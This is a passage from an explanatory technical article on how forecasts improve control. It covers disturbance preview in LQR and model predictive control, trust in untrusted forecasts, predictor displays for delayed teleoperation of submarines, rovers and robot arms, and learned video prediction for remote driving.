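The best correction has the same pattern. It is −0.618 times the sum of the present error, the first upcoming disturbance, 0.382 of the second, 0.146 of the third, and so on. A disturbance several steps away barely affects what the controller should do now, so knowing about it helps little.

The table gives the average cost from this formula and from the same calculation with effort ten times as expensive.

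| Steps predicted | Cost when R = 1 | Cost when R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 3.702 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 2.702 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 2.169 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 1.885 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 1.654 |
| All | 0.447 | 1.562 |

When R = 1, the first step of prediction achieves 85 per cent of the possible saving. When effort is penalised more heavily, the first step achieves less than half, and each later step adds 53 per cent as much as the one before, compared with 15 per cent when R = 1. If effort carried no penalty, the first step would reduce the total penalty to zero and later steps would add nothing, just as extra warning adds nothing in the biking formula once the delay has been cancelled.

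Even with complete foresight, the cost in the first case is 0.447, because the disturbances still arrive and the controller must either use effort to counter them or leave the error uncorrected.

### How far ahead is worth looking?

The rate of decline depends on the machine and on how heavily effort is penalized. Yu and colleagues simulated a controller that set an object's acceleration to make it trace a figure of eight for 200 steps, and the excess cost again fell exponentially with each predicted step. For this machine the long-run factor works out at about 0.23 instead of 0.146, so predictions of distant steps keep more of their value. This fits the longer critical preview times that people have with acceleration control.

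Liu, Lessard and Seiler (2024), in *Stochastic LQR Design With Disturbance Preview*, prove the same kind of exponential decline in a different way and apply the result to a simplified model of a Boeing 747 in level flight. The average cost is about 33.2 if the controller responds only to the aircraft's state, 29.4 if it also knows the current disturbance, and 17.8 with complete foresight. Knowing the current disturbance brings only about a quarter of the possible reduction, so most of the benefit comes from looking further ahead, which shows that an exponential decline can be slow.

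The length of a step matters too. In Liu and colleagues' other example, a weight on a spring, 20 steps of preview are very nearly as good as complete foresight, but each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the whole preview is only 0.4 seconds. Some machines already get this kind of warning from sensors. Lasers on a wind turbine can measure the wind before it arrives, and radar on a car can measure the road ahead for the suspension.

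Yu and colleagues give a case where one prediction is as good as infinitely many. An opponent chooses each disturbance, anywhere between −1 and 1, to make the cost as high as possible, with A, B, Q and R still equal to 1. A controller that knows only the next disturbance can cancel it exactly, which keeps the cost to at most 1 per step. If the opponent always chooses 1, even a controller that knows the whole future has a cost of 1 per step. One prediction is also enough when the disturbances are random but identical, since the first one reveals the rest.

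The usual method for acting on predictions is model predictive control. The controller plans the best series of corrections for the period its predictions cover, makes the first one, and then plans again with new information. For independent random disturbances, this method is optimal if the plan penalizes the error left at its end by the right amount. For other disturbances, its performance still approaches the optimum exponentially as the predictions extend further ahead.

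The excess cost over a whole task also grows with the task's length, but a little more foresight makes up for a much longer task. In the scalar example, a task ten times as long needs only about 1.2 more predicted steps to keep the total excess cost the same.

### What errors in a forecast cost

These results all assume exact predictions. Suppose instead that each forecast is the true disturbance plus an independent error, whose typical size is s times that of the disturbance. If the controller in the scalar example treats a one-step forecast as exact, its average cost is 0.618 + s².

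With s = 1, the cost is 1.618, the same as with no forecast. With s = 2, it is 4.618, almost three times the cost of ignoring the forecast. A perfect one-step forecast can lower the cost by at most 1, but a bad one can raise it without limit.

Distant forecasts affect the cost less than near ones, so they help less when accurate and their errors do less harm. In the scalar example, the second predicted step lowers the cost by 0.146 × (1 − s²) and the third by 0.021 × (1 − s²), where s is the error of that forecast. Suppose s is 0.5 for the next step, 1 for the one after it and 2 for the third. Following the first forecast lowers the cost from 1.618 to 0.868. Also following the second makes no difference, and adding the third raises the cost to 0.932.

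*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) proves a more general result of this kind for model predictive control. It gives an upper limit on regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knew the whole future. One part of the limit grows with the size of the disturbances and shrinks exponentially as the controller looks further ahead. The other part grows with the forecast errors, though errors in more distant forecasts add exponentially less to it.

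How far ahead to look depends on which part is larger. A controller facing large, roughly predictable disturbances should use a long stretch of forecasts, while one facing mild disturbances with poor forecasts should ignore the distant forecasts. In a simulation, looking further ahead clearly helped when the forecasts were fairly accurate but helped little when they were poor. The proof assumes that the controller has an exact model of how its machine responds and of how heavily each future error will be penalized.

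### How much to trust a forecast

Choosing how far ahead to use forecasts requires a rough idea of how large their errors are. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) considers a controller without that information, because its forecasts come from a source such as a neural network that gives no indication of their accuracy.

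A controller's competitive ratio is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with all disturbances known in advance. A controller is consistent if this ratio is close to 1 when the forecasts are perfect, and robust if the ratio stays below a fixed limit however bad the forecasts are. A controller that fully trusts its forecasts has a ratio of exactly 1 when they are perfect, but its ratio can grow without limit when they are wrong. A controller that ignores forecasts has a limited ratio but gains nothing from good forecasts.

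Methods that gain more from correct forecasts give weaker protection against wrong ones. Li and colleagues mention the problem of a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski and must decide each day whether to keep renting skis or buy a pair. With one known method, the skier chooses a number c between 0 and 1, then pays at most 1 + c times the lowest possible cost if a forecast of the number of days is right, and at most 1 + 1/c times if it is wrong. The limits are 1.5 and 3 when c is 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 when c is 0.1.

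Steering is harder than the ski-rental problem because a mistake at one step changes the error at every later step. A simple solution is to trust the forecasts until their total error passes a threshold and then ignore them. This is consistent and robust, but it makes poor use of forecasts that are only fairly good.

The solution that Li and colleagues prefer is to blend the two controllers. A trust parameter λ, unrelated to the λ for nerves, runs from 0 for ignoring the forecasts to 1 for following them fully. In the scalar example with a one-step forecast, the controller treats the next disturbance as λ times its forecast, and the average cost is:

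0.618 + (1 − λ)² + λ² × s²

The term (1 − λ)² is the penalty for doubting a forecast, and λ² × s² is the penalty for acting on its errors. The general limit the researchers prove has two terms of the same form. The table shows the cost for four levels of trust.

| Trust λ | Perfect forecast (s = 0) | Error as large as the disturbance (s = 1) | Error five times as large (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
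| 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 7.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 25.62 |
| Best λ for that error | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.58 |

A controller that trusts forecasts only a little (λ = 0.2) gets about a third of the benefit of a perfect forecast. If the errors are five times as large as the disturbances, its control cost is only about 40 per cent higher than if it ignored forecasts. But any fixed trust above 0 can lead to unlimited losses if the errors have no limit. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that disturbances and forecasts are both bounded.

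The best trust in the example is λ = 1/(1 + s²). A controller given s could use this value and never do worse than it would without forecasts, because its cost, 0.618 + s²/(1 + s²), stays below 1.618. The researchers designed a self-tuning controller that doesn't need s and adjusts λ as it runs. Their upper bound on its competitive ratio contains a term of the same form, which levels off as the forecast error grows, and another that depends on how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time, so the guarantee is weaker when conditions keep changing.

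In simulations of a robot following a path and of electric-car charging, the self-tuning controller did nearly as well as the best fixed level of trust chosen with hindsight. It also worked well at balancing a pole on a moving cart, a task the linear theory doesn't cover. A person might not adjust their trust as well.

The researchers also measure a forecast's error by how far it would change the actions of an ideal controller that relied on it. By this measure, a small error that sends the machine the wrong way can count for more than a large error that changes no action. Average accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to whether a forecast is good enough to act on.

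The self-tuning controller can adjust how much it relies on forecasts because it observes each disturbance one step after acting, and so can score every forecast. A forecast of events years away would be scored too late to help, and a forecast of what would have followed from an action nobody took could never be scored.

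## How does a predictor display make up for delay?

A predictor display uses a computer model of a remote vehicle to show where it will be in, say, two seconds. The operator can steer by that forecast instead of waiting for information from the vehicle to arrive, and finds out two seconds later whether the forecast was right.

The delay can come from the machine or from the link to it. A submarine responds slowly to its controls, so its depth keeps changing long after the helmsman has moved them. A rover on the Moon might respond at once, but its pictures take more than a second to reach Earth, and commands take as long to travel back.

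### From automatic controllers to submarines

*Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques* (Hall, 2004) traces the idea to H. Ziebolz and H. M. Paynter, who proposed it in 1953 for automatic controllers. Their computer would run much faster than the process it modelled. At intervals it would read the present state, calculate a future state, and let the controller adjust its settings before anything went out of range.

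C. R. Kelley's "predictor instrument", presented in 1958, put a person in the place of the automatic controller. In *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Clark, Banks and colleagues quote his description of how it could work. Fifty times a second, sensors would set an electronic circuit to the machine's present state. The circuit would then run 500 times faster than real time, covering the machine's next ten seconds in each fiftieth of a second. The operator would see the result as a path on a screen.

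Kelley tried the instrument on simulated submarines. According to Hall, beginners with a predictor quickly learned to control a complex system at least as well as highly skilled operators with standard instruments. The display showed them how the boat would respond, which operators otherwise have to learn through long practice.

The benefit depended on the task. Clark and colleagues report a comparison of four displays for manoeuvring a submarine. Tracking errors were about the same with all four, but the predictor was clearly the best for dodging a homing torpedo. In a spacecraft simulation, Kelley's group found that the choice of display made no difference to fuel use when people turned or steadied the craft. When people had to hold or follow an exact direction, they used 20 per cent less fuel with the predictor than with the next best display, and made 59 per cent less error.

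### How the display calculates ahead

The calculation for a machine controlled over a slow link has five steps. D is the round-trip delay, the time a command takes to reach the machine plus the time a picture takes to come back.

1. The computer takes the machine's position and speed from the latest report, which is already out of date.
2. It looks up the commands from the last D seconds. None of these can have affected the machine by the time it sent the report.
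3. It feeds these commands into a model of the machine, which works through D seconds of movement almost instantly.
4. It draws the result on the screen, often as an outline on top of the delayed picture.
5. It starts again from the newest report.

The outline shows where the machine will be when the operator's current command reaches it. Sheridan (1984) explains in *Review of Teleoperator Research* that the real machine gets there after a one-way delay, and the video shows it there after a full round trip. A simple test of the model is for the operator to stop moving for one round trip, after which the outline and the picture of the machine should coincide.

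So far the calculation requires no guess about what the operator will do, because it uses only commands the operator has already sent. J. E. Arnold and P. W. Braisted predicted only this far ahead in the early 1960s, when they designed a predictor for driving lunar rovers from Earth.

To predict further ahead, as Kelley's instrument did, the computer has to assume what the operator will do. Kelley included a device he called a programmer, which supplied one or a few assumed actions, such as holding the stick where it is or letting it return to the centre. The path on the screen becomes wrong as soon as the operator departs from the assumed action.

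A simpler kind of predictor has no model of the machine. It extrapolates from the present movement:

predicted position t seconds ahead = position + speed × t + ½ × acceleration × t²

The formula gives the same prediction for two vehicles with the same position, speed and acceleration, even if one is a speedboat and the other a tanker. It also leaves out the commands the operator has just sent, but it can still help over short periods. In 1966, R. Bernotat and H. Widlok tested three versions of it on skilled operators whose machine was hard to steady but had no delay, and errors fell with all three.

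Over longer periods, the model predicts much better than extrapolation. In 1991, Cheng compared the two methods for an underwater vehicle towed by a ship on a 1,200-metre cable. For predictions ten minutes ahead, extrapolation was off by about 200 metres and the model by about 15.

### One manoeuvre, second by second

Suppose an operator wants to drive a remote vehicle 6 metres forward and stop. Signals take one second each way, so D is 2 seconds. The vehicle moves at 1 metre per second while the stick is forward and stops when the stick is released. For simplicity, the operator reacts instantly.

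| Time (s) | Stick | Vehicle's real position (m) | Position in the video (m) | Position of the outline (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pushed forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | forward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | forward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | forward | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | forward | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | forward | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | released | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | released | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | released | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The operator lets go when the outline reaches 6 metres, although the video still shows the vehicle at 4. The command arrives a second later, just as the vehicle reaches 6 metres. An operator who waited for the video to show 6 metres would let go at second 8, and the vehicle would stop at 8 metres.

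The table also shows how extrapolation can give the wrong position. At second 7 the video shows the vehicle at 5 metres and still moving, so an extrapolating display would put it at 7 metres two seconds later. The model takes the stop command into account and keeps the vehicle at 6 metres.

Now suppose that at second 3 a current starts pushing the vehicle forward at an extra 0.2 metres per second. The first pictures showing the push arrive at second 4. Each new picture moves the outline forward by the drift up to the moment it was taken, but the model adds no drift for the following two seconds. The outline reaches 6 metres at about 5.7 seconds, and the operator lets go. When the command arrives a second later, the vehicle is at 6.4 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is two seconds of drift, and the outline will stay that far behind for as long as the current lasts.

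### Why the delay drops out of the loop

The outline's position is the sum of two things:

outline = last reported position + movement the model calculates from the last D seconds of commands

If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, the last reported position is where the model was D seconds ago. Adding the movement since then gives the model's position now. The operator therefore corrects a model that responds at once, and the crossover model becomes:

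rate of change of the outline = ω × (goal − outline), both as they stood d seconds ago

Here d is only the operator's own delay. In the earlier example, an operator with a 0.3-second delay and a link that added another second could correct at no more than about 0.8 radians per second. With an exact predictor, the limit returns to 3.5 radians per second, as if the link added no delay. The real machine makes the same movements as the outline, but later by the link's one-way delay.

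The American engineer Otto Smith described this arrangement for automatic controllers in 1957, and engineers call it a Smith predictor. It suits factory processes with long dead times, such as heating a liquid that must flow down a pipe before it reaches the thermometer.

Real machines don't match their models exactly. The outline's position can also be written like this:

outline = model now + (last reported position − model D seconds ago)

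The bracket contains everything the model missed, including gusts, slopes and slipping wheels. The operator sees these only when the picture arrives, then has to react, and the correction takes another one-way delay to reach the machine. The predictor therefore removes the link's delay from steering but not from correcting disturbances. The delay also matters for moving goals, since another vehicle, unlike a rock, may no longer be where the picture shows it.

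An inaccurate model also brings the delay back into the loop. If the real machine moves 10 per cent faster than the model, the operator sees a tenth of each movement one round trip late. For the operator above, who corrects at 3.5 radians per second, the loop stays stable whatever the link delay, as long as the machine's real speed is within about 38 per cent of the model's. Beyond that, some delays make it oscillate. An operator who corrects more gently can cope with a worse model. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes another remedy, smoothing the returning signals so that the delayed part of the loop responds slowly.

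### What people do without a predictor

W. R. Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied delayed control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, using a simple remote arm. Most people settled on moving the arm a little without feedback, stopping until the delayed picture showed the result, and then moving again. The researchers called this strategy move-and-wait.

Ferrell found that people did this so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take from just the delay, the time the task took without delay, and the number of separate moves. Each stop adds roughly one delay, so a ten-second task with five stops would take at least 27.5 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

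*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested whether this held for an arm that moved as freely as a human one. Black delayed the video by 3.5 seconds by recording it on tape and playing it back further along the tape. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials with and without the delay.

Nobody had told the students about move-and-wait, but they all adopted it. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Most of the extra time went into the final positioning, because precise movements needed many small steps with a wait after each. Waiting was also hard work, because the students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time and even their breathing could move it.

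Drivers can use the same strategy only if the vehicle can stop. In a 1962 study by J. L. Adams, trained operators who had to keep a vehicle moving were off course 2 per cent of the time without delay, 15 per cent with a half-second delay and 75 per cent with a two-second delay. With their predictor, Arnold and Braisted kept control of the same vehicle at a delay of 2.6 seconds, at more than twice the speed that Adams had found uncontrollable.

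Surgeons who operate through a robot face similar delays. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports that people began to alternate between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but made them slower. When the experimenters set the pace so that nobody could pause, errors kept growing and some people could not finish within 90 seconds.

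Much shorter delays also matter. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. For both speed and accuracy, the first significant difference between neighbouring steps was between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

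Chen and colleagues interpret the step from 200 to 300 milliseconds as a threshold, but a study of ten people can easily miss a smaller loss at shorter delays. In 1949, M. J. Warrick found that a lag of 60 milliseconds made people track worse, even when they didn't notice it. Chen and colleagues also suggest that people reach their limit at 400 milliseconds. They found no significant difference between 400 and 500 milliseconds, but a study this small could have missed a further drop in performance.

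### An undersea vehicle with a picture every eight seconds

Undersea vehicles without a cable send their pictures to the surface by sound, which is slow and carries little data. *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* (Verplank, 1978) works out the delay for a vehicle about 5,000 feet away. Sound takes one second to cover the distance, and a rough picture takes another eight seconds to send. An operator's first response to a picture reaches the vehicle ten seconds after the picture was taken. Just before the next picture arrives, the one on screen is eight seconds older, so the model has to predict 18 seconds ahead of it.

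Verplank simulated such a vehicle at MIT. The operator steered it with a joystick along two ridges on a computer-generated sea floor, and a small square on the latest picture showed where the vehicle would be. Without the square, the operator had to move extremely slowly to follow a ridge, and one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With it, the operator moved almost continuously and finished both ridges in three minutes, using 23 pictures.

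The square could also leave the picture if the vehicle moved out of the area the camera had last seen. Verplank therefore marked where the camera would take the next picture and the area it would cover. This made the changes in the picture less confusing and helped operators keep the vehicle in view.

Letting operators request each picture also worked well. They moved quickly, stopped, asked for a picture and waited ten seconds. They took about the same total time but needed only a third to a half as many pictures. Here the predictor made move-and-wait more efficient instead of replacing it.

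Verplank calls the results "at best preliminary". He used one set of delays and simple vehicle behaviour, and he did not simulate currents, which the model would not have accounted for.

### The MIT arm and the claim of 150 per cent

In the 1980s M. V. Noyes, who worked with Sheridan at MIT, applied the idea to a remote arm. The computer drew a line figure of the arm over the delayed video, showing where the operator's commands would move it. According to Sheridan's abstract, this reduced completion times "by 50-150 percent reliably" with delays of 1 to 3 seconds.

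Hall reports that the predictor improved "performance" by 50 to 150 per cent, but doesn't define the percentage. Hall describes two tasks. In one, people put blocks into a bin, and their score was the time taken plus a penalty for each block that missed. In the other, they traced a path, and the score combined time and accuracy. The percentage can't be a reduction in time, because a time cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

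The most likely explanation is that Noyes calculated the gain relative to the score with the predictor. If people took 50 to 150 per cent longer without the display, the display cut their times by a third to three fifths. In the block task, part of the reduction could come from fewer penalties rather than faster movement. Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, in *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, give the improvement as over 70 per cent, which is equally hard to interpret without a definition.

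Later experiments show that the gain depends on the task. In 1985 another MIT researcher, Mar, used the same overlay for a three-dimensional task with delays of up to five seconds, and people finished only 15 to 20 per cent faster. They still moved and waited, but they waited less often and covered more distance each time. Sheridan likewise writes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that a predictor saves several cycles of moving and waiting.

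In 1992 the Japanese researcher Matsumoto tested delays of up to eight seconds. Without a predictor, each extra second of delay added about 22 seconds to the time people took to pick up and place objects, which by Ferrell's rule suggests they stopped to wait about 22 times. With a predictor, the task took 40 to 60 per cent longer than it did without delay. But the predictor's outline was too imprecise to help much when people had to insert an object into a hole.

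### The phantom robot and the problem of depth

*The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, replaced the line figure with a detailed image of the arm. The operator moved this phantom against the delayed camera picture, and the real arm followed. In a preliminary target-tapping test, the phantom clearly helped people when the arm was moving freely and the delay was long.

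Bejczy and colleagues concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display. On a single flat picture, a phantom hand that seems to be touching a peg may be well in front of it, and the operator cannot see the difference because the two line up on the screen either way. *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (1992), by the same researchers, describes a system whose graphics give depth cues through perspective and lighting.

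Contact is also difficult because the arm's position then depends partly on the object it touches, whereas in empty space it depends almost entirely on the commands. When Kotoku, Takamune and colleagues had operators wrap a wire around two posts with a delay, the researchers found it difficult to estimate how the wire would affect the task. Operators might rely on touch instead, but Sheridan explains that sending forces back continuously to the hand on the control makes a delayed system unstable.

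### A real rover with a three-second delay

Matheson and colleagues tested predictor displays on a real rover in Canada. Twelve students who had never driven a rover steered it through a course of sharp turns and narrow gates, which they could see only through its camera. The researchers delayed the video by three seconds, about the total delay when driving a rover on the Moon from Earth.

The students drove the rover with live video, with plain delayed video, and with each of two predictors. In one predictor, a green shape on the delayed picture showed where the rover was now, and white shapes showed where it had been over the last three seconds. In the other, the computer cropped and stretched the delayed picture to look like the view from the rover's present position.

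With either predictor, the students finished both parts of the course significantly faster than with the delayed video alone. Each display closed at least half of the gap between the median times for delayed and live driving. They also reported less effort and frustration.

The predictors did not make the students more accurate. The students passed about equally close to the obstacles at the gates with all three delayed displays, and passed nearer to the middle only with live video. But they drove with live video last, so practice may explain part of that difference.

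Both displays assumed that the ground was flat and that the rover carried out every command properly. The computer started each prediction from the latest picture, so errors could build up for no more than three seconds. Matheson and colleagues consider these predictions good enough to be useful even on uneven ground, though the experiment didn't test that.

### When the model or the delay is wrong

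Step 2 of the calculation requires the length of the delay. If the computer gets it wrong, it replays too many or too few commands. In *Effect of variable transmission delays with a prediction cue on operator performance*, twelve operators docked a simulated spacecraft with a delay that averaged 2.5 seconds and varied by up to one second either way. They used more fuel as the delay became more variable, and an approximate predictor did not help significantly. The study's two proposed explanations are that the task was too easy for a predictor to matter or that the operators didn't trust an inaccurate one.

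People can also use a mismatch between the predictor's model and the machine as a warning. In experiments around 1971, Kelley and D. J. Prosin made a simulated vehicle's stabilising system fail. With standard displays, operators almost always lost control. With a predictor whose model they could adjust by hand, they kept some control about half the time. On average, operators with the predictor didn't notice gross failures any sooner, but they noticed small changes much sooner, because the vehicle began to depart from its predicted path.

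A prediction can also extend too far ahead. Cheng had people steer a towed vehicle to three targets in turn. In one set of runs, they reached the second target 80 per cent of the time with three or six minutes of predicted path, but 40 per cent with ten minutes. On a curved course, the operator probably changes the command several times in ten minutes, and the display cannot account for those future changes.

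Another approach lets the remote machine correct for disturbances itself. In the system Hall tested, the operator steers an idealised vehicle on the screen, which responds at once. The computer sends that vehicle's path over the link, and an automatic controller aboard the real vehicle follows it. The controller senses currents directly, so it can correct for them without waiting for a signal to cross the link.

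Eighteen people flew a simulated underwater vehicle through a course of hoops with this system. With a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds, they were faster and more accurate than without the system, even when the controller's model of the vehicle was inaccurate. With no delay, the system made them slower and less accurate, perhaps because the small differences between the idealised vehicle and the real one confused them. Hall also points out that the system depends on trust, because an operator who doubts that the real vehicle will follow the idealised one will watch the delayed picture instead and go back to reacting to old information.

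### Power stations and other slow processes

An operator in a power station can face a long delay even though the instruments are in the next room. Clark and colleagues describe how this affects the water level in a boiling water reactor. The turbine shuts down if the level rises too high, and the reactor shuts down if it falls too low. Operators control the flow of water by hand during start-up, shutdown and low-power operation.

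The level responds late, and several things affect it at once. The water's density changes as it heats or cools, the flows of water and steam both vary, and operators have to switch between pipe routes. They therefore adjust the flow, wait for a trend to appear and adjust again, which is essentially move-and-wait without a remote link.

Clark and colleagues propose a screen that shows the level over the last 40 seconds and a fast model's prediction of it over the next 40. In their example, the level is slowly falling. The operator opens the flow too far, and the predicted curve immediately rises towards the turbine limit. The operator then reduces the flow until the curve flattens, before the real level has changed much.

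A predictor also lets operators test an action before taking it. In what Clark and colleagues call the off-line mode, the controls act only on the model until the operator is satisfied and presses a switch to send the command. W. K. McCoy and G. G. Frost found that people steering a simulated Gemini spacecraft towards another craft in orbit used 7 to 24 per cent less fuel this way than when every control movement took effect at once. The method needs at least a few spare seconds, so an operator might not be able to use it in an emergency.

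The case for using predictor displays in nuclear control rooms rested on evidence from vehicles and spacecraft, because nobody had run a comprehensive set of studies on nuclear instruments. Clark and colleagues admit that some early experiments were closer to demonstrations, and that each type of reactor, and even each plant, would need its own model.

A plant can also change in ways that a model may leave out. In the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and dramatically changed several readings, including the water level. A predictor whose model assumed the valve was closed would have drawn the wrong curve. Operators could have noticed that the real level was not following the predicted curve, but they would still have had to work out why.

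## Can learned models and generated video supply the prediction?

A model of a car, like a model of a power station, can be inaccurate. According to *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023), predictors that use a vehicle model lose accuracy on slippery surfaces and in crosswinds, while predictors without a model take time to become accurate. Combining the two helps only a little.

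Even with an exact model of the car, the display shows other traffic where it was in the last picture. An oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 7 metres in half a second, so the display can be badly wrong about the position of what the driver most needs to avoid. Engineers therefore want to train models on recorded driving, hoping the models will learn how the vehicle responds and how surrounding traffic usually moves.

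### Overlays, forecast paths and generated pictures

Most predictor displays for remote driving draw something over the delayed picture, such as the car's expected path. This can work without a learned model. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites a trial with 57 participants in which a simple display improved performance by 20 per cent.

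A recurrent network can take over forecasting the path. It reads measurements one at a time, keeps a running summary of them, and uses the summary to forecast what comes next. The 2022 paper uses this kind of network.

Other systems replace the delayed video with generated video. *Latency-Free Driving Scene Prediction for On-Road Teledriving With Future-Image-Generation* describes a network that takes the delayed video, the vehicle's status and the driver's commands, and generates the view up to half a second later. It was trained on recordings of remote driving along a 1.3-kilometre route at up to 53 kilometres per hour, and predicted more accurately than a version that did not receive the commands.

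A network needs the operator's commands to predict the next view, because the same picture can come before a left turn or a right turn. Ha, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Prediction of Delay-Free Scene for Quadruped Robot Teleoperation*, gave their network identical pictures with different commands, and it generated a different view for each. Their robot also sends laser scanner measurements of areas outside the camera's view, so when it turns, the new edge of the predicted picture is partly based on measurements.

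*RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), which generates video of robots at work, was less accurate when it was given a written description of the task instead of the robot's commands. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how closely a picture matches the real one, fell by 2.1 decibels with one robot and 2.4 with another. A drop of 2 decibels means that the typical pixel error is about a quarter larger.

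*Towards Real-Time Generation of Delay-Compensated Video Feeds for Outdoor Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Chakraborty, Fang and colleagues, 2024) combines classical and learned methods for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. One network estimates the distance to whatever each pixel of the last picture shows. A simple formula calculates where the operator's commands have taken the robot, and the computer redraws the scene from that position. A second network fills in the parts of the new view that the camera had not seen.

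On recorded video with delays of up to about 0.6 seconds, the pictures predicted by Chakraborty and colleagues' method were on average closer to the real ones than those of four other methods. In fully grown crops, however, a network that predicts whole frames scored slightly better on PSNR at the longer delays. The comparison favoured their method by giving it the robot's true later positions, which a working system would have to estimate. When they ran it in real time with estimated positions, the picture sometimes jumped.

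### Five video generators and a limit of 67 milliseconds

Companies have also released general video generators, which turn a picture or a short clip into new video. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested whether five of these could serve as predictor displays without adaptation.

In this scheme, the generator takes the latest pictures to arrive and produces a short sequence of later ones. The display then shows the picture that matches the current delay. At 15 frames a second, a 200-millisecond delay is three frames, so the operator sees the third generated picture. If the delay grows to 400 milliseconds, the display switches to the sixth. A sequence of eight pictures covers any delay up to 533 milliseconds, and the model doesn't need retraining when the network slows down.

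The test video came from CARLA, a driving simulator, where a program drove a car through a town with other traffic. For each clip, the generators received nine frames and produced the next eight. Three used all nine frames, while Stable Video Diffusion and Wan I2V used only the last. Khalil and Kwon measured error as the average difference in pixel colour values between the generated and real frames, on a scale from 0 to 255.

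| Model | Error at 256 × 160 pixels | Error at 512 × 320 pixels | Seconds per frame | Error over the eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video, 2 billion parameters | 14.2 | 11.6 | 3.1 to 3.2 | rose slightly |
| LTX-Video, 13 billion parameters | 22.3 | 19.6 | 3.7 to 3.9 | rose slightly |
| Wan I2V, 1.3 billion parameters | 26.9 | 23.5 | 2.7 to 2.9 | rose steadily |
| Wan VACE, 1.3 billion parameters | 89.4 | 32.1 | 2.5 to 3.8 | started high and rose |
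| Stable Video Diffusion 1.1 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 1.3 to 1.5 | fell at the smaller size, rose sharply at the larger |

A generator has to produce a frame every 66.7 milliseconds to keep up with the video, and the generators tested took 20 to 60 times as long. Khalil and Kwon conclude that none was accurate, stable and fast enough at once. Speed was the main problem. The smaller LTX model had the lowest error and was fairly stable, but even the fastest generator, whose pictures were unusable, was only about twice as fast as LTX.

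The practical limit is tighter than 66.7 milliseconds per frame because the pictures go out of date while the computer generates them. Suppose the link delay is 300 milliseconds and one processor generates sequences back to back. Each 533-millisecond sequence has to last until the next is ready, so it must cover the link delay and two rounds of computing. That leaves about 117 milliseconds to generate each sequence, or about 15 per frame.

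Khalil and Kwon think that Stable Video Diffusion's error fell, which looks like an improvement, because its pictures were drifting towards a vague, generic scene. An average over the whole sequence would not reveal this drift. They can't explain why the larger LTX model did worse than the smaller one.

The study has many limits, most of them listed in the paper. It used one simulated town, one graphics processor, and picture sizes that the generators were not mainly trained on. The paper doesn't report how many clips were used. The study had no human operators, and the generators worked only from pictures, without the driver's commands. It also didn't test the simplest alternative, leaving the last picture on the screen, so it can't show that an error of 11.6 is better than no prediction.

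Khalil and Kwon do not rule out generated video, but they expect it to need training on driving and much faster computation. Later work suggests that speed may be the easier problem. *RynnWorld-Teleop* (July 2026) adapts a Wan generator to produce a robot's view from a person's hand movements, then trains a faster model to imitate it, which makes real-time use possible. However, the person operates a robot that exists only in the video, so the system does not have to match a real robot's current surroundings.

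### The car missing from the picture

A fast video generator can still leave out something important. *Multi-Agent Video Prediction* (Zhang, Gurumadaiah and Zhang, 2026) used a video predictor to keep a remote driver's picture going when the network fails. The predictor took 50 milliseconds per frame, just fast enough for video at 20 frames a second.

In one of their clips, the predictor starts from two real frames and generates the rest. In the ninth frame of the real video, a white car enters from the side and crosses in front of the vehicle. In the generated video, the motion stays smooth and the car never appears. The researchers call this novel-object blindness. A better predictor would not fix it, because the two starting frames contained no information about the car.

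In the proposed remedy, software on the vehicle detects new objects and sends the outline of each one, which takes about 2 kilobytes, compared with 100 for a full picture. An image generator then draws an object inside the outline, and the predictor continues from the corrected frames. The average time before a new object appeared on the screen fell from 500 to 275 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels about 7 metres in 500 milliseconds and nearly 4 metres in 275.

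The outline comes from the vehicle's camera, but the image generator invents what is inside it. An operator might therefore see a car in the right place that looks very different from the real one.

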